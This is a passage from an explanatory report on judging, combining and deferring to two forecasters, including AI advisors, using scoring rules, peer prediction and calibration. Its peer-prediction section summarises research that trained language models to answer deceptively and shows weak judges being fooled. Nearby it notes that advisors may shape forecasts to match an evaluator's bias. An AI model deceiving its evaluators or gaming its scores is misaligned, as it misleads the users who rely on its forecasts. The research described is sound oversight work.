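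The same forecasters greatly underestimated deaths. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Separate teams can therefore agree closely on one part of a problem while their combined forecast is badly wrong on another. Teams that are kept apart can still read the same epidemiological models, even though they can't copy each other.

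Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%.

When the panel lacks the information, this method can penalize a forecaster who has it, as A and B show. If the panel's median is 10% on all 100 questions, A matches it perfectly, while B's average squared distance from it is 0.031, so B's ability to pick out the 14 risky questions is scored as error. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range risks to humanity, where this drawback is serious because useful knowledge about unusual threats may be rare.

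### Letting a later forecast settle the question

Giving the reference forecaster more information reduces this problem. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do so by having forecasters take turns. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one. After every forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes, and the last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a forecaster moved the probability from *q* to *q*′ and the last forecast is *r*, the payment is

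*r* ln(*q*′ / *q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*′) / (1 − *q*)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 30% earns 0.29 if the market closes at 40%, but loses 0.12 if it closes at 10%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. The last few participants get a flat fee, because no later participant is far enough removed from them to judge their forecasts.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, so no participant gains by lying if the others are honest. They assume that participants are rational, start with the same beliefs, and have private information that is independent given the outcome. The last forecaster then effectively combines everyone's information.

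The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* expresses scepticism about markets that settle at their own final price, comparing them to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but its participants had expected real outcomes to settle it, so the result is no evidence of how people would trade if they knew that only other traders' opinions mattered.

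A company could instead wait for a better-informed evaluator. In 2027, it might promise to score its advisors in 2036 against the judgment of an expert panel or a more capable AI system. If the evaluator knows everything the advisors knew and more, and gives the correct probability based on that information, its judgment is right on average, so proxy scoring applies.

Scoring forecasters against such a judgment can even be better than scoring them against the outcome. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and the evaluator will learn something that changes this to 60% or 0% with equal probability. The variance of the evaluator's probability is 0.09 and that of the outcome is 0.21, so luck affects the scores less. This method also works for the supplier that got an emergency loan, although the evaluator may still be very unsure what would have happened without the loan.

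An advisor that expects the evaluator to be biased has a reason to match that bias in its forecasts. If it believes an event is 30% likely but expects the evaluator to say 10%, it can expect to score best by forecasting 10%. The evaluator may also have read the advisor's forecasts or, if it is an AI system, been trained on them. The company still has to choose an advisor in 2027, before it has any scores.

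### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. For example, if the estimate rises from 20% to 50%, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The procedure repeats this for all pairs of participants and never uses the correct answers.

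The group used about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects and models ranging from 135 million to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

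Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with the usual approach of asking a language model to judge the answers. The judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Their explanation is that a weak expert relies on the answers it reads more than a strong one, which can work out the answer alone, so a misleading answer does more damage to the weak expert's predictions and gets a lower score.

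The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. Correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, so the differences between methods are more informative than the size of the correlations.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
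| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, peer prediction on average favoured wrong answers, so Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All of the questions were exam-style, so the experiments don't show how well the method would rank forecasts about 2036.

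Scoring forecasters against each other can also fail when many of them are dishonest. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored better than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. Using a much smaller expert reduced this problem, but not consistently.

Comparing just two advisors also poses a mathematical problem. If the expert's probabilities are coherent, Bayes' theorem implies that each advisor's answer makes the other's more predictable by exactly the same amount. The two advisors therefore gain equally, and separating them requires a third answer. In the experiments, the method often distinguished an honest model from a deceptive one with only two participants, but this must be due to something else, such as inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities.

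In slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues describe a simpler rule that does work with two advisors. The rule treats the advisor that better predicts the other's answer as the stronger one. Their example is a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while those who say three don't expect anyone to say four.

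The rule gives sensible results for the report's two pairs of forecasters. B can predict A's forecast every time, because A always forecasts 10%. A can't tell which questions B considers risky, so A's best strategy is to guess 0.01% every time, which is right on 86 of the 100 questions. The rule therefore picks B, who does have more information. C and D could each guess the other's forecast on 32 of their 40 questions, so they tie.

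But the rule assumes that both advisors are honest, reason perfectly and start with the same beliefs. An advisor could beat the rule by answering at random, which nobody can predict, while honestly predicting the other's answer. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believes that the circle turns five times, and knows that most people say three, might also look like the stronger expert.

### AI systems make the same mistakes

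All these methods use agreement as evidence of truth, but it is weak evidence when forecasters make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
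| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. A panel of the best available models may therefore provide less independence than a panel of weaker ones.

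*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, so if the models had erred at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

The problem persists in more recent tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

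These figures come from multiple-choice tests, where one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similar training data, and people might choose the same wrong options. The scoring methods fail in either case, because they require errors to be independent given the true answer. Forecasters can also share errors for other reasons, such as starting from the same market price.

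Shared errors can also go undetected. If every forecaster in the surrogate scoring example copied a single source that is wrong 20% of the time, their answers would always match. One answer would be "yes" 38% of the time, and two or three answers would all be "yes" equally often. The three equations would then give error rates of zero, so the evaluator would treat a flawed source as the truth.

Scoring two advisors by their agreement with a panel can reverse their ranking if the panel has shared errors. Suppose a panel is wrong on 20 of 100 yes/no questions. One advisor makes the same 20 mistakes. The other makes 10, of which 5 are the panel's and 5 are its own. The first advisor agrees with the panel on all 100 questions and the second on 80, so the first scores higher despite making twice as many mistakes.

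Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for being right where the grader was wrong. A later AI evaluator could similarly favour an advisor built by the same company.

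Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of grader and model against known answers. On settled questions, a company can measure how often its panel is wrong and whether either advisor tends to be wrong at the same time. If the panel is wrong 20% of the time, an advisor with independent errors should disagree with it at least 20% of the time, so perfect agreement would suggest that they share errors. The check is less useful for distant questions, where the shared mistake may be about something that hasn't happened yet. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, and comparing their forecasts with each other would not have revealed the shared error.

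## What should a user do with two advisors when neither is better for everyone?

A user who knows their decision threshold can choose between A and B without deciding which is more accurate in general. Someone who acts on a 2% risk should follow A, whose elementary score at that threshold is 0.018 per question, compared with 0.031 for B. Someone who acts on a 20% risk should follow B, which scores 0.038 there, compared with 0.080 for A. For a company that can lose 100 on each supplier, choosing the right advisor saves about 1.3 per supplier at the 2% threshold and 4.2 at the 20% threshold.

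The evidence for B at 20% is stronger than the evidence for A at 2%. B's lead at 20% is about twice its standard error. A's lead at 2% is 0.75 times its standard error, and B would have been ahead if two of the three surprises among the 86 questions had not happened. A is still the better choice for the cautious user, but another 100 questions could easily change that.

### When the threshold varies

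A company that faces several thresholds can weight the elementary scores by how often it expects to face each threshold, which amounts to choosing a proper scoring rule. Both forecasters' elementary scores are straight lines for thresholds between 0.01% and 10%, so a company whose thresholds all lie in that range needs to know only its average threshold. It should follow A if that average is below 3.5% and B if it is above.

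If the company's thresholds span a wider range, it needs to know how many decisions fall at each threshold and how much is at stake in them. Suppose half of its decisions have a threshold of 2% and half have a threshold of 20%. A then averages 0.049 and B averages 0.034, where lower is better. A would do better only if at least 77% of the decisions were at 2%. If the decisions at 2% protect against losses ten times as large as those at 20%, A does better once they make up 25% of all decisions.

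The ranking of real forecasts can also change with the weights. Loveday and colleagues compared the Australian weather bureau's automated thunderstorm forecasts with the official ones, which meteorologists edit by hand. The official next-day forecasts scored better with equal weight on every threshold, but the automated ones scored marginally better with all the weight on 9.5% and 29.5%, where the bureau's thunderstorm warnings change category. The meteorologists often capped their forecasts just below 30%, which helped users with thresholds above that but hurt those with thresholds in the high twenties. If the upper category had started at 35% instead, the official forecasts would have scored better whatever the weights on the two thresholds. A newer automated system beat both under either weighting, so a user with access to it would not have had to choose between the other two.

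A company that knows the price of each contract before it buys can also switch between advisors, following A when the threshold is below 3.5% and B when it is above. On this record, switching does exactly as well at every threshold as following B with the 0.01% forecasts corrected to 3.5%. The switching point depends on the same three events as the correction, so it is just as uncertain.

### Using both forecasts

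The company may be able to combine C's and D's forecasts instead of choosing between them. C and D have the same Brier score, but C recognises eight safe suppliers and D recognises eight others that will fail. The table compares two ways of combining their forecasts. Simple averaging takes the midpoint of the two forecasts, while full pooling uses the rate at which events happen for each pair of forecasts.

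| Questions | Events | C | D | Average | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0% | 37.5% | 18.75% | 0% |
| 24 | 12 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 8 | 62.5% | 100% | 81.25% | 100% |
| Brier score | | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

Averaging loses part of the benefit because it pulls the certain forecasts towards the middle. C is right to say 0% on the first eight questions, and the average replaces this with 18.75%. DeGroot and Fienberg warn that the average of two calibrated forecasters may not be calibrated. In their extreme example, a perfect forecaster always says 0% or 100%, and another always says the base rate of 10%. Their average is 5% for every event that doesn't happen and 55% for every event that does. DeGroot and Fienberg also considered picking one of the two forecasters at random for each question. This keeps the forecasts calibrated, but they are never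 more refined than those of both forecasters.

Combining the forecasts can improve the Brier score without helping every user. If backup contracts cost 10, the company pays 320 by following C. The average puts every supplier above the 10% threshold, so the company would buy all 40 contracts and pay 400. With full pooling it would pay 320, the same as with C alone. At every threshold, full pooling does exactly as well as whichever of C and D is better there. It therefore benefits only users who face thresholds on both sides of 50%, or who don't know which side theirs is on.

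In other cases, two forecasts together help every user. In DeGroot's example, worked out below for 16 questions, two experts jointly reveal the outcome.

| First expert | Second expert | Questions | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 9 | 9 |

Each expert is calibrated, since the event happens after one in four of their 25% forecasts and three in four of their 75% forecasts. The event happens whenever the experts agree and never when they disagree. Each expert alone has a Brier score of 0.1875. Averaging their forecasts lowers the score to 0.164, and fully pooling their information lowers it to 0.

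The company could not have worked this out from the forecasts and the experts' calibration alone. Suppose the event had not happened when both experts said 25%, had happened once in each group of three questions, and had happened on eight of the last nine questions. Both experts would still be perfectly calibrated, but two forecasts of 25% would mean that the event was impossible instead of certain. To learn what a pair of forecasts means, the company generally needs outcomes from questions where the experts gave that pair.

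For the same reason, DeGroot notes that it is difficult to call both advisers experts. A user might adopt either one's probability if it were the only one available. But after hearing the first adviser, the user would normally want to combine the two probabilities instead of adopting the second.

### When a second forecaster adds nothing

According to DeGroot and Fienberg, a user who knows the first forecaster's number can ignore the second forecaster exactly when learning the second's number would never change the probability of the event. A adds nothing to B, because A always says 10%. D does add something to C, because when C says 62.5%, the event is certain if D says 100% and has a 50% chance if D says 37.5%.

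This condition is stricter than dominance. In the example with two coin tosses, a forecaster who says 80% or 20% dominates another who says 60% or 40%. But someone who hears both can say 90%, 70%, 30% or 10%, which improves the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15, so a dominated forecaster may still be worth consulting. In 1995, Clemen, Murphy and Winkler drew attention to this difference between choosing one forecaster and combining forecasts.

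With enough settled questions, an evaluator can check whether a second forecaster helps by using a test of forecast encompassing. Let *f* be the first forecast, *g* the second and *y* the outcome. The evaluator looks for the weight λ that gives the combination *f* + λ(*g* − *f*) the best Brier score:

λ = Σ(*y* − *f*)(*g* − *f*) / Σ(*g* − *f*)².

The first forecaster encompasses the second if the second's best long-run weight is zero. To test this, the evaluator calculates (*y* − *f*)(*g* − *f*) for each question and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, with the standard error calculated as in the Diebold–Mariano test.

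| Forecaster added | To | Best weight | Average divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | 50% | 2.7 |
| C | D | 50% | 2.7 |
| B | A | 90% | 3.0 |
| A | B | 10% | 0.4 |

C and D have identical average scores, so the equal-accuracy test showed no difference between them. The encompassing test on the same 40 questions gives significant evidence that each adds something to the other. A company that ran only the equal-accuracy test might have concluded that the choice didn't matter and dropped one of them.

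The result for A and B is consistent with DeGroot and Fienberg's condition, but A is still worth keeping in practice because mixing it with B improves on B's scores. A mixture of 90% B and 10% A raises B's forecasts of 0.01% to about 1%. The mixture's Brier score is slightly better than B's, and its logarithmic score is 0.244, far better than A's 0.325 or B's 0.373. A adds no information about which suppliers are risky and only protects against B's overconfidence. Someone with a threshold of 2% should still follow A alone, since they would not act on the 86 questions if they followed the mixture.

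The test covers only weighted averages, so in DeGroot's example it would lead to equal weights and a score of 0.164, when a score of 0 is possible. Adding forecasters also does not always help, as the median of all 274 Metaculus bots did far worse than the median of the ten best.

### Learning the weights as answers arrive

If the company has no record of its advisors' performance when it starts using them, it can begin with equal weights and adjust them as questions settle. The standard method, exponential weighting, multiplies each advisor's weight by exp(−η × penalty) after each settled question, where η is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights change. The company's forecast is the weighted average of the advisors' forecasts.

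If every penalty lies between 0 and 1, as with the Brier score, this method has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. After *T* questions with *N* advisors, and with the best choice of η, the company's total penalty exceeds that of the best single advisor by at most

√(*T* ln *N* / 2).

The proof follows the total weight. It starts at *N*, with a weight of 1 for each advisor. At the end it is at least exp(−η*L*\*), where *L*\* is the best advisor's total penalty, because that advisor's own weight is part of the total. But each time the company suffers a penalty of *x*, the total weight shrinks to at most exp(−η*x* + η²/8) times its previous size. Putting the two facts together, the company's total penalty is at most

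*L*\* + (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8,

and setting η to √(8 ln *N* / *T*) makes the last two terms add up to the stated limit. The table gives the limit for two advisors.

| Questions | Largest possible excess, total | Largest possible excess per question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 0.006 |

On 100 questions, the guarantee allows an excess more than twice as large as the gap between A and B. But it covers every convex score between 0 and 1, and some scoring rules have stronger guarantees. With η set to ½, the total excess on the Brier score is never more than 2 ln *N* for *N* advisors, or 1.39 for two, however many questions there are.

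If the company uses the logarithmic score, it can set η to 1, which means updating its trust in the advisors by Bayes' theorem. The weighted average then gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that the better of the two advisors gave it, so the company's total score exceeds that advisor's by at most ln 2, or 0.69. With A and B, the company would average 0.332, close to A's 0.325, regardless of the order in which the questions settled and without knowing in advance that A would do better.

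A user with a single threshold cares about the elementary score instead. That score jumps when a forecast crosses the threshold, so a weighted average of two forecasts can lead to a worse decision than either forecast's average loss would suggest. The user can avoid this by picking one advisor at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to the weights. The square-root guarantee then applies to the expected total loss.

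All these guarantees are relative to the best single advisor, but pooling the advisors' forecasts can do better. The company can set a higher benchmark by treating the average of C and D as a third advisor. This increases the square-root limit by only 26%, because ln *N* grows slowly.

The more serious limitation is that the weights change only when questions settle. Suppose the company asks one question a week and each answer takes a year. It can keep 52 sets of weights and use each set once a year, after the answer to that set's previous question arrives. Each set is then used for only one question in 52, which multiplies the square-root limit by √52, or about seven. The weights would stay equal for over a decade for questions about 2040, and would never change for the question about the supplier that got an emergency loan.

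### Advice for unknown users

The makers of an AI advisor publish one set of probabilities for many users whose thresholds they don't know. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that optimising a single score can leave some of these users badly served. They define a forecaster's regret under a scoring rule as the forecaster's total penalty minus the total for someone who stated the overall rate of the events every time, a rate known only afterwards. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper rule whose penalties stay between −1 and 1.

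If this error grows more slowly than the number of questions, every user's average regret shrinks towards zero. The converse also holds, so no weaker condition would protect everyone. In the record of A and B, the overall rate is 10%, which is the forecast A always gives. B has a better Brier score than A, but a user with a threshold of 1% loses 0.021 more per question by following B than by following A. If B kept making the same errors at the same rate, that user's total regret would grow without limit.

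Ordinary calibration protects all users, but it is harder to achieve than necessary. One common measure of calibration error takes the gap, at each stated probability, between the number of events that occurred and the number the forecasts implied, then adds up these gaps. When the events can follow any pattern over *T* questions, the Foster–Vohra procedure guarantees an error that grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3), and no procedure can guarantee growth slower than *T*^0.528. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised procedure whose expected U-calibration error grows like √*T*. Ignoring constant factors, a million questions would give about 10,000 for the Foster–Vohra rate, 1,500 for the lower limit on calibration error and 1,000 for the U-calibration rate.

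As with dominance, questions with several outcomes are harder. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can be well calibrated on each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error on the whole question.

U-calibration can rule out an advisor that would harm some users, but it often doesn't show which of two acceptable ones is better. C and D are both calibrated, so no user would have done better with the overall rate than with either of them. A has no regret, although A knows only that rate. A publisher with two advisors who pass the test still has to either consider who is likely to use the forecasts or publish a combination of the two.

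### Judging two experts without outcomes

When no outcomes are available, the user is like a juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other and can't judge the subject personally. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who rate experts, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Goldman wrote about human experts, and some of the five work quite differently with AI advisors.

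A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, or whether they support the conclusion, but Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. Fluency is even weaker evidence with AI advisors, since language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Unanswered objections may still be informative, but a user should be careful about letting another model judge the debate, since larger deceptive models fooled the judges that Qiu and colleagues tested.

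The user can learn more from the advisors' arguments by checking the parts that don't require expertise. If an advisor says a supplier will fail because it missed a loan payment in March, the user may be able to find out whether the supplier missed it. A false premise is a reason to trust the advisor's other premises less, though the forecast could still be right.

Goldman shows with Bayes' theorem that a second expert's agreement is evidence only if the expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an advisor endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The advisor's endorsement raises the probability to 80%. If a second, equally reliable advisor also endorses the claim, the probability rises to 94%, provided the two advisors' endorsements are independent given whether the claim is true. If the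 second advisor instead agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, the probability rises only to 86%. If the second is equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong, the probability stays at 80%.

Goldman denies that a novice should simply side with the larger group, because the agreement of a guru's followers adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion, even if they are exactly as reliable as the guru. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a user should expect agreement among ten models to provide much less evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

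**Appraisals.** Human experts have degrees, licences and professional reputations. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement, because the people who award them check that candidates have learned what established experts believe. AI advisors have benchmark scores and leaderboard rankings. A leaderboard that scores forecasts against outcomes, as ForecastBench does, gives the user a track record collected by someone else. If another model does the grading, the scores may reflect errors that the two models share.

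Goldman also suggests that people trained by a proven expert are likely to have similar expertise. The closest equivalent for AI is a new model from a developer whose last one did well. That is a reason for some initial trust, but the new model may make different errors, so the company should test it before relying on it as much as the last one.

**Interests.** To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI advisor's maker may also gain from some answers, for example on whether a customer should buy more computing services or whether a competitor's product is safe. If two advisors come from different makers, the user can give less weight to the one whose maker has a stake in the question.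 This won't help with a bias that both makers share, which Goldman considers especially hard for a novice to detect.

The company can ask each advisor the same question many times in separate sessions, changing only which firm would benefit from the answer. If the forecasts change, the company has evidence of bias without knowing the outcome. It can look for the inconsistencies described earlier in the same way. Such experiments are easy with AI systems but almost impossible for a juror to run on human witnesses, who remember what they said before.

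Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for choosing between experts, and explains how a novice can use them. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. A novice can therefore confirm that an expert knew something in advance without learning how the expert knew it. A car owner can likewise check whether the repair a mechanic recommended fixed the car. A juror seldom has time to look up experts' past successes, but a company can put hundreds of questions with known answers to two AI advisors in an afternoon, as long as it guards against the advisors having already seen the answers.

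Track records are therefore easier to obtain for AI advisors than for most human experts, and the other four sources are mostly weaker or harder to interpret. But a track record covers only questions whose answers can now be checked. Nobody will ever be able to observe whether the supplier would have failed without its loan, so the company has to reason from the advisor's record on similar suppliers and from whatever it can check in the arguments.

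Some philosophers are more pessimistic than Goldman. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that we should stop looking for a solution, because novices who try to settle such conflicts won't reliably end up with better justified beliefs. This is a serious worry for a user who has only the two advisors' arguments to go on, but less so for a company that can run its own tests.

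### Letting an advisor decide

Whatever evidence the company gathers, it has to decide whether to act on an advisor's forecasts or its own opinion. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out exactly what a person must believe to prefer an expert's judgment to their own for every decision. The person must have total trust in the expert, which means that for any quantity and any level *t*, if the person learned only that the expert's estimate was at least *t*, their own estimate would also be at least *t*.

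For a single yes/no event, the condition is that the user would give the event a probability of at least *t* on learning that the forecaster did, and at most *t* on learning that the forecaster gave it at most *t*. Dorst and colleagues call this simple trust. They cite Levinstein's 2019 proof that a user has simple trust in a forecaster on an event exactly when the user expects the forecaster to be at least as accurate as the user under every proper rule that meets some technical conditions.

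The condition can fail for B. Suppose a user's own forecast is 10% for every supplier, and the user thinks the rates in B's record are the true ones. If the user learns that B's forecast is at least 50%, the user's probability becomes 50%, which satisfies the first part of the condition. If the user learns that B's forecast is at most 1%, the user's probability becomes 3.5%, which violates the second part. The condition fails at levels from 0.01% to 3.5%, exactly the range in which A beats B, because A's forecast is what this user already believed.

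Expecting an expert to have a better Brier score is not enough reason to trust the expert in every decision. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a user gives an event a 40% chance. Half the time, the expert says 90%, and the event happens in 80% of those cases. The other half, the expert says 40%, and the event never happens. The user expects a Brier score of 0.165 from the expert, compared with 0.240 from their own forecast. But if the user acts only when the forecast is above a threshold of 85%, following the expert means acting on every 90% forecast, for an average loss of 0.085. Never acting has an average loss of 0.060. The user should therefore take the expert's advice at most thresholds, but not at 85%.

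With more than two outcomes, trusting the expert on each possible event doesn't guarantee that the user should let the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which the user has simple trust in the expert on every event and assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27% to three outcomes. A bet pays 29 on the first outcome but loses 3 on the second and 13 on the third, so the user expects to lose 0.26. Yet the bet looks profitable under every set of probabilities that the user thinks the expert might hold, so the expert is sure to recommend it. Total trust rules out such cases because it also covers estimates of quantities, such as the profit on the bet.

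Total trust doesn't require the user to copy the expert's numbers. *Local Trust*, an online explanation of the theory, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident. When Alice says there is a 75% chance of rain, the user thinks the chance is 70%. The user would still rather let Alice decide whether to take an umbrella than rely on their own initial estimate of 40%, whatever the stakes. But it would be even better for the user to hear Alice's forecast and then use 70% themselves.

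The theory compares an advisor with the user, not with a second advisor. A user who begins with the 50% base rate can totally trust both C and D on whether a supplier will fail, since both are calibrated. To compare the two advisors, the user can suppose they have already heard one. After C says 62.5%, the user should not hand the decision to D, because D might say 37.5% when the chance given both forecasts is 50%. For the same reason, the user should not hand the decision to C after D says 37.5%. Once the user has heard either of these forecasts, the other advisor's forecast is useful only in combination with it.

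A user doesn't need outcomes to apply these conditions, but does need a view about how the advisor errs, which may differ by subject. Suppose a company learns only that the advisor has put the chance of an event at 5% or less. If the event is a supplier's bankruptcy, the company might also say 5% or less, having checked hundreds of similar forecasts. If it is a breakthrough in AI by 2040, the company might remember how often forecasters have underestimated progress and say 15%. It would then have reason to let the advisor decide about the supplier, but to make its own decision about the breakthrough after hearing the advisor's forecast.
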